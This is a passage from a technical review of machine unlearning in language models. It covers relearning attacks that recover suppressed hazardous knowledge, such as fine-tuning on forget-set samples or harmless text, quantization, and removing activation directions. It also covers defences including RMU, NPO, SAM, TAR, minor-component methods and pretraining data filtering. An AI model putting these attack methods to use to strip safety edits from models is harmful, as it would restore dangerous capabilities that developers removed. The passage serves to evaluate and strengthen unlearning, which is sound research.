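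Deeb and Roger also tested whether the attack recovers knowledge that is certainly present. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the random birthdays until the model reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the early layers still held every date. Accuracy fell to 32% on the unlearned birthdays and was 72% on others that the model was meant to keep. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 92%.

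A low recovery rate would be harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger point out that an edit could hide each fact in a different part of the model. Retraining on T might then uncover only the facts in T, while those in V stayed hidden but intact.

### When the facts are related

High recovery is misleading if T teaches something about V. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on other questions from the set. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it had never seen the authors before fine-tuning and so had no knowledge to recover. The questions must share patterns that a model can learn, perhaps in how the wrong options differ from the right one. A relearning test on TOFU would count this gain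 as recovered knowledge unless the tester ran the same attack on a reference model and subtracted that model's gain.

The problem may be unavoidable for skills. Deeb and Roger note that their test cannot cover an ability such as coding, because practice on some programming problems teaches a model to solve others. Many hazardous abilities are partly skills, so a tester cannot rely on independence and has to compare the unlearned model's progress with a reference model's.

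Newer tests confirm the 2024 result for separate facts. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on Llama-3.1-8B, using 80% of each forget set as T and the rest as V. They tested RMU and MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions.

| Questions | Original model | RMU | RMU, then retraining on T | MLP Breaking | MLP Breaking, then retraining on T |
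|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 27.0% | 51.5% |

In four of the six cases, accuracy returned to within about six points of the original. Some of the remaining loss may reflect general damage to the model rather than removed knowledge, because the RMU edit used for biology had also lowered the model's general exam score from 65.1% to 45.5%.

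### Recovery from text without the answers

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that an attacker with none of the forget set can recover unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning on harmless public text, an effect known as benign relearning. They chose 15 WMDP questions that a model had unlearned, found public articles on related subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from them. They made sure that the paragraphs contained no direct answers to the test questions. They then fine-tuned unlearned models on the paragraphs and asked them 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 10.

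| Zephyr-7B, unlearned with | Original model | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| GradDiff | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

These edits used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Hu and colleagues found such edits particularly easy to reverse, but relearning also worked when the unlearning had changed all the weights. In one such case, relearning raised the score from 1.27 to 6.2.

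The scores probably overstate how much knowledge the models recovered. They measure how relevant a reply is, and the unlearned models wrote little more than broken fragments, so part of the rise may come from restored fluency. Fine-tuning on background text about influenza could restore fluency without restoring any dangerous knowledge.

A test on copyrighted text avoids this problem. Hu and colleagues made a Llama-2 model memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn it. They then fine-tuned the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione that included none of the excerpt. Afterwards, its continuations of 15 passages matched the original wording much more closely, and some were verbatim. The novel's exact sentences can't be worked out from facts about its characters, so they came from the model's weights.

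Hu and colleagues found that relearning easily restored multiple-choice accuracy to a model edited with RMU, but they could not get the model to complete sentences again. The attack was much more effective when they knew which layer RMU had changed.

### Why harmless text works

To find out how text without an answer can bring the answer back, Hu and colleagues built an artificial case. They trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn the lists. The model no longer produced the pair at all. They next fine-tuned it on the parts of the lists that ended at "Anthony", so the training text never included "Mark". How often "Anthony Mark" came back depended on how many times the pair had appeared in each of the original lists:

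| Length of fine-tuning | 1 appearance | 3 appearances | 5 appearances | 7 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The unlearning had made each name less likely but had not removed the association between them, so once "Anthony" became likely again, "Mark" did too. Other training text worked less well. Lists of women's names restored the pair 20% of the time, while gibberish, or Japanese text ending in "Anthony", did so 9% of the time.

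Hu and several of the same colleagues later concluded, from a benchmark called BLUR, that text on the same topic as the forgotten material revives it best. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two flaws in that comparison. The on-topic datasets were larger, so one pass through them gave the model more training. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so measuring it only at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and reported the highest recovery for each, the advantage of on-topic text largely disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text in Latin worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

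They propose that the form of the sentences matters more than the topic. To test this, they had models unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors and then asked for the authors' full names. One model, for example, had to name the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. They compared two kinds of fine-tuning data:

- **Same topic:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
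- **Same form:** questions asking for the full names of different authors.

They measured the similarity of two sentences as

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one).

"Cat" and "cot" differ by one edit in three characters, so their similarity is 0.67. The same-form questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the same-topic questions averaged 0.23.

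After 50 steps of gradient ascent, no amount of same-topic training brought the names back, but a few updates on same-form questions did, even though only the same-topic questions contained the missing names. An attacker who already had the answers in one form could therefore still fail to make the model give them in another. The model had to produce the full name exactly, so chance can't plausibly explain the successes, and the knowledge error of this test is close to zero.

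Yoon and colleagues explain the result by separating each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name. Gradient ascent made the template much less likely but suppressed the name less. Training on questions about other authors restored the template, and the name returned with it. To check this, they reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning. Unlearning then suppressed the templates and names about equally, and after 50 steps of it, same-form training no longer recovered the names.

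This explanation fits TOFU well because its questions are so uniform, but it is less convincing for natural text. In the Harry Potter comparison, the three sets of fine-tuning text had similarities of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 to the test questions, which is too little variation to support any conclusion about form. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a different pattern for WMDP, where fine-tuning on a few biology samples also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, but samples unrelated to the forgotten material restored nothing. Fine-tuning may work when it reverses whatever the edit suppressed, which would explain both the TOFU and WMDP results. The edit may have suppressed a sentence pattern in TOFU and a general response to hazardous-looking text in WMDP.

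### Recovery in a network that people can read

Nobody can look at the weights of a large language model and see whether they still hold a particular fact. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, therefore studied two-layer networks small enough to read. Each network learns to recognise when a logical formula is true, such as

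(x1 and x2 and x3 and x4) or (x5 and x6 and x7 and x8) or ...

Each x is an input that is either on or off, and each bracket is a clause. The weights in the first layer show which inputs the network has grouped together, and therefore whether it still encodes a clause. Kodama and colleagues treated each clause as one piece of knowledge and erased a target clause in three ways. The first was gradient ascent. The second was task vectors, in which they trained a copy of the network further on the target and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original network. The third was distillation, in which a second network learned to imitate the first using only data without the target.

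They chose settings that made the network miss the target clause every time while still recognising the others. They then fine-tuned it and counted the epochs, or passes through the training data, until it accepted 80% of inputs that satisfied the target clause. The table gives the median number of epochs for formulas whose clauses share no inputs.

| Erased with | Fine-tuned on the target clause | Fine-tuned on all clauses | Fine-tuned on other clauses only |
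|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 9 epochs | 37 epochs (54% of runs failed) |
| Task vectors | 10 epochs | 10 epochs | 14 epochs (17% of runs failed) |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | No recovery within 60 epochs | No recovery within 60 epochs |

After gradient ascent or task vectors, the weights pointed in almost the same direction as the original weights, so the network had kept its encoding of the clause. After distillation, they were roughly at right angles to the original weights. The distilled network had never trained on the target clause, so it is the closest thing here to a reference model. By that comparison, relearning the target after gradient ascent took 7/17, or about 40%, of the effort of learning it for the first time. The last column separates the methods far more sharply, because training on data without the target restored the clause only in networks that had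 already learned it.

A network that accepted every input would also pass this measure, so the networks that Kodama and colleagues fine-tuned only on inputs satisfying the target clause could have passed partly by accepting inputs they should have rejected. This is a less likely explanation for recovery from other clauses, because the distilled networks got the same training and never recovered.

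Kodama and colleagues considered two ways in which unrelated training might revive a clause. The edit might be so slight that any small disturbance would undo it, or training might push the weights back toward their original values. To distinguish these, they split each neuron's weight change during fine-tuning into a part along the line of its change during erasure and a part at right angles to it. The part along the line of erasure averaged at least 91% of the length of the fine-tuning change in every setting, and usually more than 96%. For a clause with four inputs, a random change would average about 42%.

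This is good evidence against random drift, but the inputs within a clause play interchangeable roles, so erasure and ordinary training may each tend to change all of those inputs' weights by similar amounts. The two changes would then lie along the same line even if they were unrelated.

Xiao and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They used principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the model's activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the few directions with the most variation, and retraining often reversed over 90% of the movement there. They derive an approximate formula for the share reversed along direction k after t training steps:

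share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² t),

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it will have reversed only about 2% along the second. Changes along the main directions are therefore the cheapest to undo, and those are the changes that most unlearning methods make.

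The formula assumes that training behaves almost linearly and that the attacker's data vary in the same main directions as the forget set. An experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports the formula. They took a method that already resisted relearning fairly well and steered it away from the 32 main directions, which lowered cybersecurity accuracy after the attack from 37.2% to 31.6%. Steering it away from 32 random directions made almost no difference.

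### Measuring the cost of relearning

A tester can also measure how much training it takes to bring a capability back, such as the number of steps, examples or hours of computation needed to reach a chosen accuracy. Deeb and Roger object that this measurement means nothing unless it is compared with the training needed to teach a reference model that never had the knowledge, which is hard to determine when the knowledge comes from pretraining. Suppose an unlearned model reaches 60% accuracy after 200 steps. This is evidence of suppression if the reference model needs 5,000 steps, and evidence of removal if it needs 210.

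Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one is practical when the facts are invented. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned several versions of a Llama-2 model on the TOFU facts they had unlearned and compared their progress with that of a model retrained without those facts. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, or by training them to say "I don't know", regained the facts quickly. The paper's own method slowed relearning more, but the model still regained the facts faster than the retrained model learned them.

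The number of steps needed to reach a threshold ignores everything that happens on the way. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, instead add up the model's remaining error over the whole course of relearning. Write e(t) for the error on the forget set after t steps, and e* for the lowest error that training can reach. The relearning convergence delay is

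delay = ∫ [e(t) − e*] dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

In practice they sum over a fixed number of steps. Suppose e* is zero and an unlearned model's error halves with every step, from 0.80 to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The five errors sum to 1.55. If a reference model's error goes from 0.80 to 0.72, 0.64, 0.56 and 0.48, its sum is 3.20. The two models start with equal errors, but the unlearned model's delay is about half the reference model's.

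The definition assumes that training always ends at the same lowest error wherever it starts. Tran and Woo also prove an upper limit on the delay, on the assumption that the loss is convex, which the loss of a deep network is not:

delay ≤ (λ_max / λ_min) × (current loss − lowest loss).

The λs measure how sharply the loss curves in its steepest and shallowest directions. When their ratio is large, the loss is shaped like a long, narrow valley, and gradient descent progresses slowly. The limit also applies only to plain gradient descent with a particular step size.

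Another approach is to measure how much information the fine-tuning data put into the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, do this in bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits on that question. For n training examples, the measure is

excess description length = (sum of the losses on each example just before training on it) − n × (final average loss on new examples).

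Suppose a tester fine-tunes two models on 100 four-option questions, and both end with an average loss of 0.5 bits on new questions. The first model has a loss of 2 bits on each of the first ten questions and 0.5 on the rest. Its total is 65 bits, an excess of 15 over the 50 bits that a constant loss of 0.5 would give. The second improves steadily from 2 bits to 0.5, for a total of about 125 and an excess of 75. They reach the same accuracy, but the first model absorbed a fifth as much information from the data. It probably had the ability already, and the fine-tuning brought it out.

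Memorising random labels doesn't count towards the measure, since it doesn't help with new examples. But Donoway and colleagues also show that one example can sometimes determine which of many possible rules applies, so a model may learn something new from very little data. A small excess is therefore better evidence of existing knowledge if a reference model needs a much larger excess. Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and simple artificial cases, and the result always depends on the training algorithm.

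### Slow relearning as an obstacle to training

A model can be slow to relearn knowledge it still has, because some defences make fine-tuning difficult without removing the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested one such defence, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. They tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, and found settings that restored the model's accuracy to the level the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. An attacker with the weights can run the same search in private, so a tester should try many settings and report the least fine-tuning that recovered the knowledge.

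The convergence delay is especially prone to this problem. Tran and Woo's limit depends partly on the shape of the loss, which can slow training even if the model has kept its knowledge. Their unlearning method mixes random noise into the weights, partly to make this shape less favourable for training. It gave image classifiers a long delay under gradient descent. When they added the same noise to methods for removing nudity from an image generator, and relearned with a more advanced optimiser, Adam, the delay was slightly shorter than without the noise. Both the task and the optimiser changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but a ranking of methods by delay clearly may not hold in another setting.

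The format of the training data also affects how many samples a model needs to relearn. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned biology from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it from research papers. Each tended to need fewer samples when the new data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. A tester who uses the other format will overestimate how many samples an attacker needs if the attacker knows which format the developer used.

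Sometimes ordinary fine-tuning fails while a simpler method works. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) studied image classifiers that had unlearned one class of pictures, such as ships. Fine-tuning on a few of those pictures mostly failed to restore the class, but the network's internal features still grouped the forgotten pictures together. Ha and colleagues used the features of one such picture, or the average features of a few, to replace the final-layer weights for that class. This restored much of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on the other classes by at most one point.

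Their attack shows that failing to recover knowledge by fine-tuning doesn't establish that the knowledge was removed, but the attack needs a control too. The technique comes from work on recognising classes that a network has never seen, so it might also succeed on a network trained without the forgotten pictures. The attack would show that the unlearned network had kept something only if it recovered more from that network than from this control.

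General damage can also look like resistance. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and ran a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Each got the same fixed amount of fine-tuning, and its gain on WMDP fell into one of three ranges:

| Effect of the unlearning method | Number of methods | WMDP accuracy regained |
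|---|---|---|
| Almost no change to the model | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Loss of target knowledge, with general text mostly unaffected | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Severe damage to the whole model | 3 | 0 to 1.2 points |

RMU regained 27.4 points. If a smaller gain were the only criterion, the best methods would be the three that had removed nothing and the three that had wrecked the model. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate identifies the first three, because a model that never lost its knowledge scores close to 100%. But the rate is low for both wrecked models and successfully unlearned ones. To tell those apart, a tester has to check that the model still performs well on other subjects and can still learn new material at a normal rate.

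## Methods that edit a trained model

Most unlearning methods start from the trained weights and continue training on a loss with two parts:

total loss = L_forget + λ × L_retain.

Lowering L_forget makes the model worse on the forget set, lowering L_retain keeps it good on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between the two. The methods differ mainly in L_forget, which measures something easy to compute, such as the probability of an answer or the position of an activation. Training can lower L_forget without changing whatever stores the knowledge, which helps explain why so many of these edits only suppress it.

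### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct text, and gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to text y after prompt x, training lowers

L_GA = average of log π(y | x) over the forget set.

This loss has no minimum. It is −0.7 for a text with a probability of one half and −13.8 for one in a million, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple classifier to show why this is harmful. Each step lowers the correct answer's score in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the probability the model gives that answer, so this factor grows from 0.5 to 0.99 as the probability falls from 50% to 1%. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on answers the model is already unlikely to give. When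 Zhang, Lin and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a Llama-2 model forget some of TOFU's invented authors, the model's general performance soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish.

Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds the usual training loss on the retain set:

L = L_GA − λ × (average of log π(y | x) over the retain set).

The extra term helps, but the model can still collapse. On the smallest TOFU task, both versions took six steps to get closest to a model retrained without the authors' data, and then quickly got worse. A developer has to stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern in when to stop.

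Both forget losses depend only on the model's output, so any change that makes the text less likely satisfies them. To see what remained inside such a model, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned it to match the original model's activations on part of the forget set. Its accuracy on held-out cybersecurity questions rose from 25.2% to 58.6%, slightly above the 57.6% it had before unlearning. The fine-tuning used other questions, so most of the held-out knowledge must still have been in the model. This attack requires the original model, which an attacker could use directly, but it is useful for diagnosis.

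### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to stop the collapse. They took DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, and kept only the rejected answer. With π₀ for the original model's probability and β for a positive constant, the loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^β) over the forget set.

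Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight for each text:

weight = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β).

With β = 1, the weight starts at 1, falls to 0.2 when the text is a ninth as likely as it was originally, and to 0.02 when it is a ninety-ninth as likely. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple logistic model, the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

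The fading weight protects the rest of the model, but it also nearly stops training on an answer once that answer is unlikely, so the association behind it can survive. Zhang and colleagues' statistical test could not detect this because it compared only outputs, before any attack, although it used the right baseline, a retrained model. With 10% of the TOFU authors to forget, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that kept the model useful while producing outputs that the test could not distinguish from the retrained model's. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, however, the NPO model relearned faster than the retrained one when fine-tuned.

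### Representation misdirection

RMU, the method Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark, works on activations instead of outputs. Write h(t) for the edited model's activations at one layer for token t, h₀(t) for the original model's, and u for a random direction of length 1 that stays fixed throughout. The two losses are

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text,

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over ordinary text.

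The first loss pulls the activations for hazardous text towards one arbitrary point, and the constant c sets how far away that point is. The second, the retain loss, penalizes changes to all other activations. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues computed both losses at layer 7, gave the retain loss a weight of 1,200, and changed only layers 5 to 7.

An earlier version of RMU steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that the direction didn't matter, and that the effect came from making the activations larger, which later layers could not process. The method is weak because those later layers keep their original weights, so anything that cancels the disturbance lets them work as before. Łucki and colleagues cancelled it by removing one direction at each layer. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*,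 add that an attacker can fine-tune the whole network, while RMU changes only three layers.

Li and colleagues took a failed attack as a sign of resilience. They searched for 2,500 steps, more than seven hours on one processor, for a suffix that would make an RMU version of the 34-billion-parameter model Yi answer a hazardous question. The attack had worked on the unedited model in under 50 steps. But they tried only two questions and one kind of attack.

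### Recovery by rounding the weights

People often quantize a model, rounding its weights to a few allowed values so that it runs on cheaper hardware. With 4 bits per weight, there are only 16 values. Suppose they are 0.01 apart and an edit has moved a weight from 0.0320 to 0.0322. Both round to 0.03. A change of 0.0002 alters the rounded value of only about one weight in fifty, so the edited model is nearly the same as the original after rounding, and the knowledge that the edit was meant to remove can return.

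Quantization is an extractor that uses no data about the target and little computation, so it cannot supply an answer that the model does not already contain. Small edits are vulnerable to it, and retain losses and low learning rates keep edits small. Xiao and colleagues list quantization as a known way to revive unlearned knowledge, but leave testing their own method against it to future work.

### Flattening the loss

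Several methods try to make the edit itself harder to reverse. Fan and colleagues treat unlearning as a game against an attacker who may move the weights θ by a small distance ρ in any direction d:

minimise over θ: [max over ‖d‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + d)] + λ × L_retain(θ).

They solve it with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the forget loss at the current weights.
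2. Move the weights by ρ·g/‖g‖, approximately the small change that most undoes the unlearning.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point and use it, with the retain gradient, to update the weights from step 1.

For small ρ, this amounts to adding the penalty ρ‖g‖ to the forget loss, which steers training toward weights around which the loss is flat. Fan and colleagues applied the method to NPO on Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned on a few samples from the biology forget set. Both edited models scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions before this fine-tuning.

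| Fine-tuning | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 20 samples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 samples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 60 samples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

SAM's advantage is large for the smallest attacks and shrinks as the attacker uses more samples. Xiao and colleagues ran a much longer attack on Llama-3.1-8B, making 100 passes through the material for about 160 cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on the held-out questions reached 57.1% after plain NPO and 57.7% after NPO with SAM, so both models had recovered fully. SAM protects a small neighbourhood around the unlearned weights, and a long enough attack can move the weights outside it.

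Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, extend the approach to activations. They train a probe to separate harmful activations from harmless ones even after small worst-case changes, then freeze it and train the model until the probe labels forget-set activations as harmless. The added loss is −log p(harmless | h), where h is the activation and p is the probe's probability. They report that their method resists several attacks better than earlier methods did. But if an auditor used a similar probe on such a model and found nothing, that would be very weak evidence of removal, because training had aimed at that result.

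### Simulating the attack during training

Step 2 of SAM is in effect a fine-tuning attack one step long. The method TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), prepares a model for much longer ones through meta-learning, in which training takes account of what further training would do. In outline, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how much the copy has recovered, and changes the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. The loss has the form

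L = average over simulated attacks of L_forget(attack(θ)) + λ × L_retain(θ).

TAR is meant to produce safeguards that survive thousands of fine-tuning steps. But the number of steps is only one part of an extraction budget, and the loss covers only the attacks the developer simulates. As with RepNoise, a convincing test of TAR would search over many settings, including optimisers, learning rates and data formats that its training left out.

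### Moving further from the original weights

An unlearned model that stays close to the original may need only a little further training to recover what it unlearned. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers unlearn individual training pictures, which cut accuracy on those pictures to around 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone restored that accuracy to nearly 100%.

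Two properties of the weights predicted how well a classifier resisted. One is the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights. The other is linear mode connectivity, which holds when every mixture of the two sets of weights, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, also performs well. If no region of poor performance separates them, training can slide from one to the other. Siddiqui and colleagues built methods on this finding that resisted relearning better than earlier ones. A simple loss of this kind would subtract a reward for distance from the original weights θ₀:

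L = L_forget + λ × L_retain − γ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The distance between a model's weights before and after editing cannot by itself certify that information was removed. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, can change the weights greatly without changing any output, so the model would retain all the information it had before.

Tran and Woo repeatedly merge the model's weights with freshly drawn random ones. If each merge replaces 1% of every weight, about 37% of the original contribution is left after 100 merges and less than 1% after 500. Enough merging turns the network back into an untrained one, which certainly removes the target but also removes everything else, so training on the retain loss has to rebuild the rest as the merging proceeds. The mixed results with image models described earlier do not establish how much merging a large language model can undergo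 and still work well.

### Targeting minor components

Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU, May 2026), follows from their finding that relearning quickly reverses changes along the directions in which activations vary most. MCU takes those directions out of the loss, so that training has to make its changes elsewhere. Before unlearning, they run the original model on the forget set and record the average activation and the directions of greatest variation. They then subtract the part of each activation that lies along these directions, v₀ to v_(K−1):

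P(h) = h − Σ (h · v_k) v_k.

Testers use the same subtraction to cancel a refusal direction, but here it removes 8 or 32 directions and applies only inside the loss. The best results came from combining it with MLP Breaking, whose usual loss is

L_forget = average of max(0, h · h₀ / ‖h₀‖²) over the forget set.

This is 1 when an activation is unchanged and 0 when it is at right angles to the original. MCU replaces h and h₀ with P(h) and P(h₀).

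Most of the resistance comes from a third component, the 2025 method Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR). A layer's weight update is the product of the activations entering the layer and the gradients at its output, and CIR removes the most common directions from both before each update. On cybersecurity, adding MCU to MLP Breaking lowered accuracy after the attack by less than four points, while adding CIR lowered it by more than eighteen.

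### The methods under comparable attacks

Results like these are easiest to compare in terms of an extraction budget B and an accuracy margin δ. A capability is (B, δ)-removed if no extractor within budget B scores more than δ higher on the edited model than on a reference model that never had the capability. This δ is unrelated to the δ in certified unlearning.

The table gives the strongest recovery for each language-model method on WMDP among the attacks described so far, with one exception noted below. "Fine-tuning" means Xiao and colleagues' 100-pass attack on Llama-3.1-8B, which needs full access to the weights and was scored on the held-out cybersecurity questions. For RMU, the activation edit by Łucki and colleagues did better. None of these attacks included a reference model, so the last column shows what δ would have to be if such a model scored 25%, the score expected from random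 guessing.

| Method | Budget B | Original | After edit | After extraction | MMLU, before and after edit | δ needed (no reference model tested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.1% | 57.0% | 65.1%, 61.3% | 32.0 points |
| NPO | Fine-tuning | 57.6% | 23.9% | 57.1% | 65.1%, 60.6% | 32.1 points |
| RMU (Zephyr-7B, biology) | Removing one direction per layer, found with the original model | 64.4% | 29.9% | 64.7% | 58.1%, 57.1% | 39.7 points |
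| NPO with SAM | Fine-tuning | 57.6% | 27.7% | 57.7% | 65.1%, 60.1% | 32.7 points |
| MLP Breaking | Fine-tuning | 57.6% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 65.1%, 61.8% | 30.8 points |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | Fine-tuning | 57.6% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.1%, 65.0% | 12.2 points |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | Fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 65.1%, 64.7% | 6.6 points |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | Fine-tuning | 57.6% | 26.2% | 28.5% | 65.1%, 65.3% | 3.5 points |

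The exception is GradDiff, for which matching the original model's activations recovered slightly more, 58.6%.

The missing reference model hardly matters for the first five rows, because a model without the knowledge would have to gain about 30 points from the attack to explain the results. The conclusion for the last two rows depends on how a reference model would score. If it reached about 31%, as one did in Deeb and Roger's birthday test, those two methods would have removed everything this attack can detect. If it stayed at 25%, some knowledge would remain.

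In biology, the fine-tuning attack on the GradDiff model raised held-out accuracy to 69.0%, five points above the original model. Some of that gain may be noise, since only about 29 biology questions were held out, but the model may also have learned from the training questions as well as recovering lost knowledge.

Small test sets also make the ranking at the bottom of the table uncertain. The held-out cybersecurity set had about 41 questions, so the three-point gap between SAM and MCU is little more than one question. SAM did better on cybersecurity, but MCU did better on biology (26.4% against SAM's 31.4%) and on dates of historical events (30.9% against 36.9%). Xiao and colleagues chose how many directions to remove by looking for low accuracy after the attack, which favours MCU, although most values they tried gave similar results. On another model, Qwen3-8B, cybersecurity accuracy still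 reached 36.4% with MCU.

### What strong edits cost

RMU lowers overall exam scores only slightly but causes large losses in nearby subjects, on both Yi-34B and Zephyr-7B. Yi's overall MMLU score fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%, but its virology score fell from 57.2% to 22.3% and its computer security score from 84% to 46%. These subjects are useful to doctors and to people who defend networks. Li and colleagues point out that their encyclopedia retain set gives the method no way to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary virology.

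Knowledge outside the retain set is the most at risk of unintended damage. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tests a penalty meant to stop a model from hiding knowledge instead of erasing it, and measures accuracy on the retain set and on separate facts that the model should also keep. At a penalty weight of 0.0001, the unlearned model was highly vulnerable to attack. A weight of 0.001 made it more robust with no visible loss of accuracy. At 0.01, accuracy on the separate facts fell but accuracy on the retain set held up, so a developer who checked only the retain set would have missed the damage. Accuracy on the retain set fell only at a weight of 1.

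Making a model resist relearning can also harm its other abilities. In Fan and colleagues' tests, Zephyr-7B scored 42% on MMLU after NPO with SAM, compared with 57% after RMU. When Yan and colleagues used NPO with SAM to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, its score on the retained material fell close to zero after enough steps. CIR and MCU seem to do much less harm, leaving MMLU scores almost unchanged. Their retain sets came from biology and computing text, which may protect neighbouring subjects better than encyclopedia text does. But Xiao and colleagues report only the loss on general text and the overall MMLU score, which also looked good for RMU on Yi-34B, so their results don't show whether those subjects were protected.

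Li and colleagues suggest that a company could limit the harm by serving the edited model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security researchers. Their proposal is for models behind an online service, while the experiments above edit open models such as Zephyr, Yi and Llama in research settings. Google DeepMind staff worked on *From Dormant to Deleted*, an Alibaba researcher on MCU, and Amazon and IBM researchers on the SAM study, but their involvement doesn't show that any company uses these methods in a released model.

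## Methods that keep the capability from forming

A developer who controls training can try to stop a capability from forming instead of editing it out afterwards. Some developers filter hazardous text out of the training data. Others train a new network to copy a model that has already undergone unlearning, or confine the hazardous knowledge to a few weights and then delete those weights. These methods cost far more than a short edit to a finished model, but they come closer to the standard because researchers can compare the result with a model that never learned the material. Sometimes the result is such a model.

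### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. One model saw everything, and the others saw data from which a filter had removed text on hazardous biology. The full filter works in two stages:

1. A language model lists key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Any document with fewer than two of these terms passes, which lets through about 92% of the pretraining documents.
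2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and rejects those that look hazardous.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and rejected everything with two or more listed terms.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on subjects other than biology. On WMDP's biology questions, they scored at about chance when O'Brien and colleagues had them rate each answer separately, a format that makes it harder to guess by comparing the options.

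O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that edits a finished model so that its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones. Before fine-tuning, the two methods performed about equally. They then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the edited ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, which had therefore only suppressed the knowledge.

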